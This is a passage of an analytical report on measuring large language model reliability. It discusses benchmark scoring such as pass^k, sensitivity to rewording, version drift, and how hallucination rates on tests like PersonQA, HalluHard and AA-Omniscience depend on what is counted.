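A model could therefore be "less reliable" and still be more accurate. Suppose an older model faces 100 questions and gets 40 right and 10 wrong, with no usable answer to the other 50. A newer one gets 65 right and 30 wrong and avoids 5. The newer model is more accurate, but it gives three times as many wrong answers, and the share of its answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 32%. A user who checks nothing is misled more often, while one who checks everything gets more done. Zhou and colleagues cared mostly about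 users who don't check answers or who miss errors when they do, and for those users the paper's title is reasonable. But the title can mislead readers into thinking that GPT-4 got more questions wrong than GPT-3 because it had become worse at them.

Four academics in Spain commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). All took it seriously, but three had reservations. Josep Curto noted that the people who checked the answers were not experts in the subjects. Andreas Kaltenbrunner thought that anagrams, additions and geographical questions were particularly hard for a language model and that few people use one for them. Anagrams are a fair example, because a model processes tokens that usually contain several letters, which makes rearranging letters awkward for it in a way that it isn't for a person.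 Kaltenbrunner's objection weakens the study as an estimate of everyday error rates, but it weakens the main argument less, because an ordinary user can't tell which simple tasks are awkward for a model.

The most serious criticism was that the models were out of date. Pablo Haya pointed out that Nature had received the article in June 2023 and published it more than a year later, after OpenAI had released GPT-4o and a preview of the reasoning model o1. He expected the conclusions to hold for GPT-4o, which was technically similar to its predecessors, but not necessarily for o1. When he tried o1-preview by hand on the paper's example prompts, it did much better on the ones GPT-4 had failed.

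Zhou and colleagues answered with examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and concluded that all three problems persisted. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models reasoned for over 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer with no warning that the task was beyond them.

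Neither side's examples show how common the failures were, which would require counting them. Zhou and colleagues chose pairs in which a model solved a hard problem and failed an easy one, and such pairs would exist even if the model failed only one easy question in ten thousand. Haya used questions that GPT-4 had already failed, which has the same weakness as Benjamin Todd's retest of Gary Marcus's examples. Both sides can be right, because o1-preview probably made fewer errors than GPT-4 on these tasks, and it still made some that a person wouldn't expect.

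### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a test called Humanity's First Exam, after the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, it measures whether models can solve simple tasks, and slight variations of them, every time. It has 544 elementary prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic capabilities. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. Most people could answer it easily, but a model has to read the words, count the letters, recognise five colours and follow the format, and a mistake in any step makes the answer wrong.

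The prompts form 136 families, each with four variations on one task. Each model answers every prompt six times, and the main score is a family version of pass^4. To get full credit for a family, a model must be able to answer all four prompts correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

This scoring is severe. If pass^4 is estimated from the six answers using the method Yao and colleagues proposed for τ-bench, one wrong answer leaves 5 of the 15 possible groups of four without an error, so the prompt scores one third. The model would then lose two thirds of the credit for a family because of one mistake in 24 answers.

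OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, a week before the exam (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Astra came first on the exam's public leaderboard, ahead of Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, 2026). The last column below converts each reported score into an error rate per attempt, assuming that every attempt had the same chance of going wrong, independent of the others.

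| Model | Family pass^4 | Score when one success is enough | Implied error rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 86.9% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8% | 100% | 1.0% |

For Astra, the sixteenth root of 0.924 is about 0.995, so a model that is right about 99.5% of the time has a 92.4% chance of being right 16 times in a row. Rojas puts the top twelve models between 99.3% and 100% when one success is enough, so these questions are well within the capability of all twelve. The gap between Sol and Neon is one and a half families out of 136, too small to say which is better.

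Rojas also writes that the best model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong, which misreads the score. The model missed about one thirteenth of the credit, but credit is given by family, and each family requires 16 correct answers. Someone who asks one easy question once should get a wrong answer much less often than one time in thirteen.

How much less often depends on how the errors are spread across questions. Attempts at the same question are not independent, because whatever makes it difficult is present each time. If the letters on a sign are blurred, they are blurred on all six attempts, and a variation that uses the same sign will probably cause errors too. Suppose that Astra answered 92.4% of the families perfectly and was right only half the time on every prompt in the rest. Its score would still be 92.4%, since it would almost never get all 16 answers right in one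 of the remaining families. It would also score close to 100% when one success is enough. But its average error rate would be 3.8%, nearly eight times the figure in the table.

A single error rate per attempt would therefore be misleading. A model whose 0.5% error rate is spread evenly gets about one in 200 simple requests wrong, whatever the request. If the errors were clustered, most users would never see one, but someone whose daily work resembled one of the ten or so bad question families would see one half the time. That person would find the model nearly useless, but the problem would be easy to discover. Evenly spread errors are harder to guard against because users can't tell from the kind of question when to expect one. A table of results by family would help users more than the ranking does.

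The overall score also combines text and image results. A user who only types questions needs the text results separately, because whether a model can see which letter is blue has little bearing on whether it can work out a date. Reasoning settings also make models harder to compare, as they do on GPQA Diamond. Rojas notes that the leaderboard covers about eighteen models at particular settings and that scores change with the amount of computing a model uses per answer.

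Google says that frontier models made "significant progress" on the exam over the previous six months, but its announcement gives no earlier scores. The claim is plausible, partly because this kind of score magnifies small changes in per-attempt accuracy. Under the independence assumption, raising that accuracy from 98% to 99.5%, which cuts errors by three quarters, would raise the score from 72% to 92%.

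Future scores may not be comparable with these. Google opened a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data-science contests, for the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. Adding such questions will keep the exam difficult, but it will also lower the scores of models that haven't changed and make newer models look better by comparison.

LSDI's *Google lancia Humanity’s First Exam, un test per l’affidabilità degli LLM* (2026) points out that the exam is Google's own and that results published on Google's platform are not an independent evaluation. A Google model also grades the answers. Favouritism doesn't seem to be a large problem, since two OpenAI models beat Google's, but ordinary grading mistakes could be. Each model gives 3,264 answers, and if Astra's errors were spread across as many questions as possible, about 16 answers marked wrong would account for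 all its missing credit. A grader that wrongly failed one correct answer in 500 would produce six or seven of those. When models are this accurate, the grader has to be more reliable than they are, much as label errors come to dominate a saturated benchmark.

The exam results are still the best available answer to the question that Zhou and colleagues raised, at least for late 2026. The leading models can do all of these easy tasks and do most of them every time. A small set of failures remains, and users can't learn from the published totals how to recognise them. The totals are also little guide to reliability on harder work. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's own figure, reported by IBTimes UK.

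### What rewording changes

Two people who want the same thing rarely type the same words. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording matters, using 13 models and four tests. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, GSM8K primary-school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 harder mathematics. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and a range of small open models, none of them at the frontier in 2026.

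The difficulty in such a study is making sure that rewording a question hasn't changed its meaning. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the new versions and threw out any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether each version asked for exactly the same information as the original. A separate program checked that the two versions logically implied each other. Human annotators who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with these checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test. All models ran at settings meant to remove random variation, so that differences would come from the wording.

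Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but many individual verdicts changed. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's most common verdict across the different wordings was correct for 52.7% of questions, compared with 52.3% for the original wording. That verdict differed from the original one for 16% of questions, and the wordings produced conflicting verdicts for 31%. Accuracy hardly moved because about as many questions went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Across all the models and tests, the most common verdict differed from the original for up to 23% of questions, and the wordings produced conflicting verdicts for up to 47%.

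For successive OpenAI models, the accuracy figures also show how the error rate on the original wording compares with the average over all wordings.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, all wordings | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, all wordings | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 19.4% | 22.7% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 10.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% | 43.4% | 44.2% |
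| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 9.5% | 23.7% | 26.3% |

Error rates fell on every test, both on the original wordings alone and over all wordings, but the improvement looks larger on the original wordings. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, the error rate on MATH-500 fell by a factor of about ten on the original wordings and about six over all wordings. On GSM8K, the factors were 3.2 and 2.2.

That difference has two possible explanations besides sensitivity to wording. The models may have seen the original questions in training, which would make the original scores too high and the reworded ones closer to the truth. Or some of the rewordings may be faulty, which would make the reworded scores too low. On GSM8K, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, even though they ranged from very weak to fairly strong. Such different models would be expected to have similar losses if a few percent of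 the new versions had become ambiguous or lost a necessary detail. The human checks don't rule out faults in a few percent of the rewordings, although Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking left their conclusions unchanged. Faulty rewordings could explain much of a four-point drop in accuracy, but they can't easily explain why verdicts conflicted for 31% of GPT-3.5's questions on TruthfulQA while its average barely changed.

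Models that failed one version of a question often got at least one other version right. Faghih and colleagues used this to improve accuracy somewhat by having a model reword the question before settling on an answer. Users can also reword a question themselves, but only if they have some reason to suspect the first answer.

A follow-up, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), proposed a measure called accessibility (A), the share of a question's equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. Two scores are derived from it, Access@k (the model answers at least one of k wordings correctly) and Reliable@k (it answers all k correctly). These are pass@k and pass^k with a new, randomly chosen wording for each attempt.

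A user needs more than the average of A to choose between models. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while another has a 60% chance on every question in any wording, so both have an average accessibility of 60%. With five wordings, the first model scores 60% on both Access@5 and Reliable@5, while the second scores 99% on Access@5 and 8% on Reliable@5. The second is better for someone who can recognise a right answer and keeps trying, and the first is better for someone who needs the answer to be right every time. With two wordings, the two scores add up to 2A for each question, so if two models have the same average, the one with the higher Access@2 has a Reliable@2 that is lower by the same amount.

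Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks and found 118 pairs whose average accessibility was within two points of each other. In 53% of these pairs, the model that did better on Access@5 did worse on Reliable@5. For example, GPT-5.4-Mini and the small open model Qwen-3 1.7B were nearly tied on a test of choosing the right software tool and giving it the right inputs. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed, but 6.8 points behind when one success was enough.

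Accuracy is also a less reliable guide to consistency when two models have similar scores. In 24% of the 164 pairs within three points of each other in accuracy, the more accurate model had fewer questions that it answered correctly in every wording. Accuracy was a good guide when the differences were larger, and it ranked the full set of models in roughly the same order as consistency did. Measuring consistency might therefore help a user choose between the two current leading models, but it isn't needed to choose between a model from 2022 and one from 2026.

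The share of questions whose result depended on wording varied widely between tests. For the median model, it was 55% on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU and between 20% and 24% on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the tool test. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, because most models failed most of those questions in every wording.

Since a model can give different answers even to identical prompts, some of this variation might not come from wording. To check, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording with randomness turned on. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, a pair of answers to the same question was more likely to include one right and one wrong when the wordings differed than when they were identical. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, this happened in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. In the one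 exception, the model got only about 1% of the test's questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

Models were between 0.5 and 11.3 percentage points less likely to succeed on all five attempts when each attempt used a different wording than when all five used the same one. A pass^k score from a single wording therefore overstates how dependable a model is for people who phrase things their own way. Including variations in Humanity's First Exam was a sound decision, as only repeating each prompt would probably have produced higher scores. The same problem arises with instructions to agents, which can fail at any of several steps.

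Newer or larger models were usually better on these measures, though seldom on every question. When Faghih and colleagues moved to larger models within a family, 24% of GSM8K questions became more accessible on average and 5% became less so. Reasoning had a more mixed effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models lost only three points of accuracy on MMLU, but 25% of the questions became more accessible and 32% less, and the share answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. Qwen3 is an older and mostly small family, so this result may not carry over to the reasoning models now at the frontier. It does show that extra reasoning can make a model less consistent in ways the accuracy score doesn't reveal.

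### Changes to a model between dates

An upgrade that breaks the answers to 5% of questions is a nuisance if users chose to upgrade, but it is worse when a company changes the model behind a name they already use. The same prompts then get different answers, so users can no longer rely on their earlier tests to predict what the model will do.

The best-known case, described in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, is a 2023 test of GPT-4 on prime numbers. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave it 500 primes and asked whether each was prime. The March version got 97.6% right, and the June version got 2.4%. Journalists asked in several headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and some users thought the result confirmed what they had noticed themselves.

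Sayash Kapoor suggested a different explanation. Every number on the list was prime, so a model that always said "yes" would get 100% and one that always said "no" would get zero. He thought that GPT-4 had never been much good at recognising primes and that further training had changed its default answer from "yes" to "no". The two scores add up to exactly 100%, which fits this well. If he is right, GPT-4 lost no ability between March and June, and both versions would have scored about 50% on a list with equal numbers of primes and composites. Kapoor offered this as a likely explanation but couldn't confirm it, because outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's training data.

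If he is right, the March result is as uninformative as the June one. A system that habitually gave the same answer could have scored 97.6%, so the score is not the proof of skill it appeared to be. Epoch AI's MMLU figures for the same two versions suggest at most a modest decline.

Whatever had caused it, though, the change in behaviour was real for anyone who had built a product on GPT-4. The June version gave less explanation. It also added accurate descriptions to the code it wrote, which could break programs that expected only code. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia who had built data tools on these models, told Scientific American that users come to trust a behaviour, it changes without notice, and their whole application starts to malfunction. OpenAI acknowledged that performance might get worse on some tasks even as most of its measures improved. James Zou, one of the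 Stanford researchers, said it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean the distance between a model's answer and a reference answer written in advance and approved by experts. The study did not compare the same service on different dates. Forty-seven participants each rated ten models' answers to 62 questions from one to five for how faithfully they matched the reference. On a scale where 0% is a perfect match and 100% is the worst possible rating, Claude averaged 47%, Gemini 49%, and the other eight, including ChatGPT, between 78% and 81%.

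These percentages reflect how far the answers were rated from a reference answer, so they are not error rates. Ratings given at random would average 50%. If ChatGPT's 80% for mathematics meant that four answers in five were wrong, it would be impossible to reconcile with the model's results on mathematics tests. Aledhari and colleagues say that a good answer can differ from the reference. They also measured how consistent each model's responses were. DeepSeek scored 0.825, close to Claude's 0.846, although DeepSeek's answers were rated much further from the reference.

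## Counting invented facts

Hallucinations are worth counting separately, because users can't tell an invented date or reference from a real one without looking it up. Published hallucination rates are hard to interpret. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5 models alone include about 1%, 72% and 81%. All three can be right, because the testers asked different questions, defined hallucination differently and divided by different totals.

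Definitions of hallucination differ. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a statement that neither the model's training data nor the documents in its context support. It excludes faulty reasoning, such as a wrong sum. In practice, the benchmark checks the source that the model cites, so a true statement with the wrong source also counts. Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers to factual questions, whatever caused them.

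### Choosing the questions and the tools

The 1% figure comes from LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on subjects the web covers well. Fan and colleagues take the figure from the GPT-5 system card, in which OpenAI reports its own tests of the model. GPT-5 models got as few as about 1% of their claims wrong, even without web access. On HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues built from specialised questions, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 72% without web access. Both tests mostly count individual claims, so the gap comes mainly from the choice of questions and from HalluHard's requirement that every claim have a source.

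Neither test resembles ordinary use. A tester would need a representative sample of real conversations to estimate how often a typical user meets an invented fact. Outsiders rarely have access to such conversations, and real questions come without an answer key. A developer could instead collect real conversations in which an earlier model hallucinated, but these would favor any newer model, as Gary Marcus's examples do.

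Models also respond differently to different kinds of difficult question. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. Models tended to guess about the obscure items and decline questions about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure paper leaves just enough trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile. A test full of invented items would therefore make the same models look more honest.

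Web access makes a large difference too. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results from Google's FACTS benchmark, which has separate parts for memory and for search. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 31% of the time from memory and 73% with search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% and 84%. The tasks differ between the two parts, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of search. Claude may also have declined many of the memory questions, so it didn't necessarily invent answers to the other 69%.

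Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that memory is still worth testing, even though most assistants can now look things up, because a model needs some knowledge to search for the right thing. For example, a programmer who mentions "MCP" usually means the Model Context Protocol, and a model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" will find nothing useful.

### One set of results, four rates

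Suppose a tester asks two models the same 1,000 factual questions. The older model answers 400 correctly and 250 wrongly, and declines to answer 350. The newer one answers 750 correctly and 150 wrongly, and declines 100. Each answer is a short paragraph with ten factual claims, and each wrong answer contains exactly one false claim.

| What the tester divides by | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
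| All claims in the answers | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| All questions | 25% | 15% |
| Questions attempted | 38% | 17% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 42% | 60% |

The newer model's hallucination rate ranges from 1.7% to 60% depending on the measure, although its answers are the same in every row. It is better than the older model on three of the measures and clearly worse on the last.

The last measure behaves differently because it divides by the number of questions a model didn't answer correctly, which falls as its knowledge improves. The newer model failed to answer 250 questions correctly and guessed at 150 of them (60%), while the older one failed on 600 and guessed at 250 (about 42%). So the newer model guessed at a larger share of the questions it failed on, but it failed on far fewer. A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs wrong answers as a share of attempted questions. Wrong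 answers as a share of questions not answered correctly are useful to a developer training a model to decline when it lacks an answer, but they don't measure the chance that a user will be misled.

Counting answers that contain a false claim, rather than counting the false claims themselves, penalises long answers. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independent of the others, an answer with ten claims has about a 10% chance of containing a false one. With fifty claims, the chance is about 39%. So if a model starts writing longer answers, more of them can contain a false claim even if its individual claims become somewhat more accurate.

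### The PersonQA reversal

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* included results on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of publicly available facts about people. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1.

Willison (2025) also reproduced the accuracy figures, which change how the results should be interpreted. The last three rows below are calculated from the first two.

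| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Remainder, presumably declined | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

This assumes that both reported figures are shares of all questions. The system card describes the test as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but o1's two figures add up to only 63%, so they can't be the right and wrong shares of its attempts.

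OpenAI explained in the system card's hallucination section that o3 makes more claims overall, which produces more correct claims and more false ones. It added that it needed more research to understand the cause. The figures partly support this explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 92 and o1 only 63. If o3 had been wrong as rarely as o1 when it answered, it would have given 23 wrong answers instead of 33. So answering more often accounts for about 7 of the 17 additional errors, and a higher error rate per attempt accounts for the other 10. That higher rate could simply mean that o3 attempted hard questions that o1 had declined. Checking this would require the results for each question, to see whether o3 also did worse on the questions that both models answered.

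Compared with o1, o3 gave more right answers but also about twice as many wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues had described the same pattern in models up to GPT-4. The smaller o4-mini was right less often than o1 and wrong three times as often.

Press reports mostly left out the accuracy figures. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* used a subheading about models showing no improvement, although o3's accuracy had risen by 12 points. Willison found the change interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines, partly because OpenAI had, as far as he could tell, published no further details of PersonQA. That is a fair objection to using PersonQA as a measure of hallucination in general, but the result still holds because all three models took the same test.

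The 1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on LongFact four months later doesn't show a complete recovery, because LongFact is a much easier test and the figure counts claims. Fan and colleagues also report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search got 95.1% right on SimpleQA, which the o3 system card had used alongside PersonQA. That score is close to the maximum, since about 3% of SimpleQA's answer key is wrong, but it reflects what the model can look up and doesn't measure how much it invents from memory.

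### Missing sources and unsupportive ones

HalluHard better shows what happened after o3, because Fan and colleagues ran several generations of models themselves. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims.

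An automatic judge then takes five claims from each answer, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDF files. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and the whole answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one.

| Average over the four fields | Without search | With search |
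|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 64.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

All these models date from 2025. The rate fell by 18 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, released four months later, but part of that drop comes from turning reasoning on. The rate still fell clearly when both versions used the same reasoning setting, by 11 points with reasoning on and 13 with it off.

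Some of the results behind the averages are odd. Search cut Claude's rate from 84% to 30% on research questions, but its rate on programming rose slightly, from 26% to 29%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, search halved the rate on programming and left the rate on legal questions unchanged. The average also combines a rate per answer, for programming, with rates per claim for everything else. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasts the results with a statement by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that language models no longer hallucinate. HalluHard certainly refutes that statement. But the article overstates the results when it says that Claude with search produces incorrect information in nearly a third of cases, since many of the claims may have been true but badly sourced.

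For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report missing or wrongly cited sources separately. Subtracting that figure from the overall rate gives the rate of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Share of claims, research questions | Source missing or wrongly cited | Real source, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6% | 46% |
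| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% |

Search removed most of the nonexistent sources from both models' answers, but for GPT-5.2 Thinking it hardly changed the number of real sources that didn't support the claim. This result is less welcome than the fall in the total suggests, because a reader can expose an imaginary paper or court case with one search but has to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't contain the stated finding.

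Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often find a paper but can't open the PDF, so they make up the missing details. They also noticed that Claude cites more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which probably explains some of Claude's advantage. An encyclopedia article is easier to read and represent correctly, but a researcher may not want one as a source. If the PDF explanation is right, better tools could prevent many of these errors without changing the model.

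The judge is a language model, and the measured rates depend on its verdicts. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims by hand. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 97% of the time on whether the source existed and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. Because the verdicts on support differed for about one claim in eight, a gap of a few points between two models means little, but Claude's fall from 60% to 30% is far too large for judging errors to explain.

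In the three fields with citations, models hallucinated more as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, because the model builds on its own earlier answers. In programming, the rate fell with each turn, as the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. A test with only single questions would miss both effects.

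### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience is the most widely quoted hallucination test of 2026 and one of the most misread. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis, models answer from memory, without tools, and a language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The headline score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer doesn't lower the score, so guessing isn't rewarded as it is on most tests.

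The separate hallucination rate divides the wrong answers by all replies that weren't correct. If a is a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, then

share of all questions answered wrongly = h(1 − a)

net score = 100 × [a − h(1 − a)]

Any one of the three published figures can therefore be calculated from the other two. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first by accuracy. In the table, an asterisk marks figures calculated from the published ones.

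| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Accuracy | 59%* | 68% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 5%* | 22%* |
| Wrong answers, share of questions attempted | 7%* | 24%* |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69%* |

Fable correctly answered nine more questions per hundred than Carbon, but when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. Carbon declined or only partly answered more than a third of the questions, and its other answers were rarely wrong. Fable's additional correct answers are therefore useful mainly to someone who can easily check what it says.

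Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the page, at 4%. It isn't among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's list, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, ranked first at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

Journalists regularly mistake this rate for the chance that an answer is false. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as wrong answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. By that definition, the two figures would add up to 142% of its answers. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that Gemini didn't get right, so Gemini gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails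 Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* correctly explains that xAI's Grok 4.20 was wrong about one time in five when it didn't have the answer.

Coverage of Gemini 4 Carbon contained two more mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate because it has the highest net score, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a rate that is probably Argon's and describes it as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates. The figure happens to be close to Carbon's share of wrong answers, which is about 5% of all the questions.

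### Summaries of a supplied document

Summarisation tests don't require the model to recall facts. The tester gives the model documents to summarise and counts the summaries that contain something the source document doesn't support. A summary is counted even if the unsupported statement is a correct fact from the model's memory, but not if it only repeats an error in the document.

The best-known test of this kind is Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard* (2023), which began with summaries of short documents. HHEM, an automatic detector also made by Vectara, judges the summaries. The leaderboard doesn't provide a continuous record of progress since 2023, which would require testing every new model on the same documents with the same detector. Nearly two years after the launch, Vectara introduced a new leaderboard with a new dataset, arguing that measurement had to evolve with the models.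 A model's score on the old documents can't be compared with its successor's score on the new ones.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a language model that Vectara developed because existing detectors had limitations. It uses examples labelled by people to judge question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. Replacing a detector, even with a better one, changes every rate without any change in the models.

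On the new dataset, some of the most capable models do worse than small ones. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) copies the results from May 2026, in which the Claude models rank in the reverse of their order on HalluHard, though the versions differ slightly between the tests.

| | Vectara, May 2026 | HalluHard, without search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku (smallest) | 9.8% | 79.5% |
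| Claude Sonnet | 10.6% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus (largest) | 12.0% | 60.0% |

A blog post titled *GPT-5.5 Hallucination Rate* gives 3.1% for GPT-5.4-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, from the same month. The reversal probably occurs because knowledge doesn't help when the document supplies the facts, and may even hurt. A small model tends to stay close to the text, while a large one has more background knowledge that it can add to the summary. A lawyer who needs a summary of exactly what a contract states would rightly count such additions as errors, but they might help a student understand an article if they are true. The test doesn't check whether they are.

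### Comparisons that hold over time

No series of hallucination measurements in this report continuously covers models from 2022 to late 2026. The available comparisons span a year or less, and in each, one tester gave both models the same questions.

| Test | Models compared | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 to o3 | All questions | 16% to 33% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | Mostly claims | 65% to 54% |
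| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | All questions | 49% to 37% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | Questions not answered correctly | 81% to 86% |
| HalluWorld, hardest items | o3 to GPT-5.5 | HalluWorld's own rate | 15.5% to 17.1% |

The two AA-Omniscience rows describe the same answers but show opposite trends, as in the invented example. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports an accuracy of 39% for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 reached 57%, according to Artificial Analysis, and the blog post gives its hallucination rate as 86%. If those two figures come from the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 but was slightly more likely to guess when it didn't know. Headlines about the 86% were accurate but misleading about whether users would see more false answers.

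*HalluWorld* (2026) is the best evidence for a sceptic. It checks a model's statements against a small artificial world whose facts are completely known, which avoids disputes about sources. On its twelve hardest combinations of task and format, where at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more, o3 did 1.6 points better than GPT-5.5, which is about a year newer. That difference is too small to show a decline, and results on the hardest combinations may not represent the rest of the benchmark. Still, if hallucination were falling everywhere, GPT-5.5 should have been clearly ahead.

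Scores on the old and new versions of AA-Omniscience also suggest improvement, although Artificial Analysis warns against comparing them directly. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best net score was 13, for Gemini 3 Pro, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later the best score was 54. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the answers, with little effect on its overall index, and then dropped the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the change in questions probably hides part of the improvement. The best models of late 2026 almost certainly give far fewer wrong answers from memory, relative to correct ones, than the best of a year earlier. A good part of this improvement comes from Google's models declining to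 answer, which Claude Fable 5.1 does much less.

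## Checking whether a model knows when it may be wrong

A model can warn its user by declining a question or by stating how confident it is in its answer. Either signal can help the user more than a few extra points of accuracy. Suppose model A gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and never expresses doubt. Model B gets 10 wrong but flags 20 answers as doubtful, including 9 of the 10 wrong ones. A user who checks B's 20 flagged answers and corrects the mistakes has one wrong answer left. With A, the user would have to check about 80 answers to get down to one wrong answer, because nothing shows which ones are wrong.

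B's advantage depends on which answers it flags. If B had flagged 20 answers at random, it would have flagged only about two of the ten errors, and A would be the better model.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

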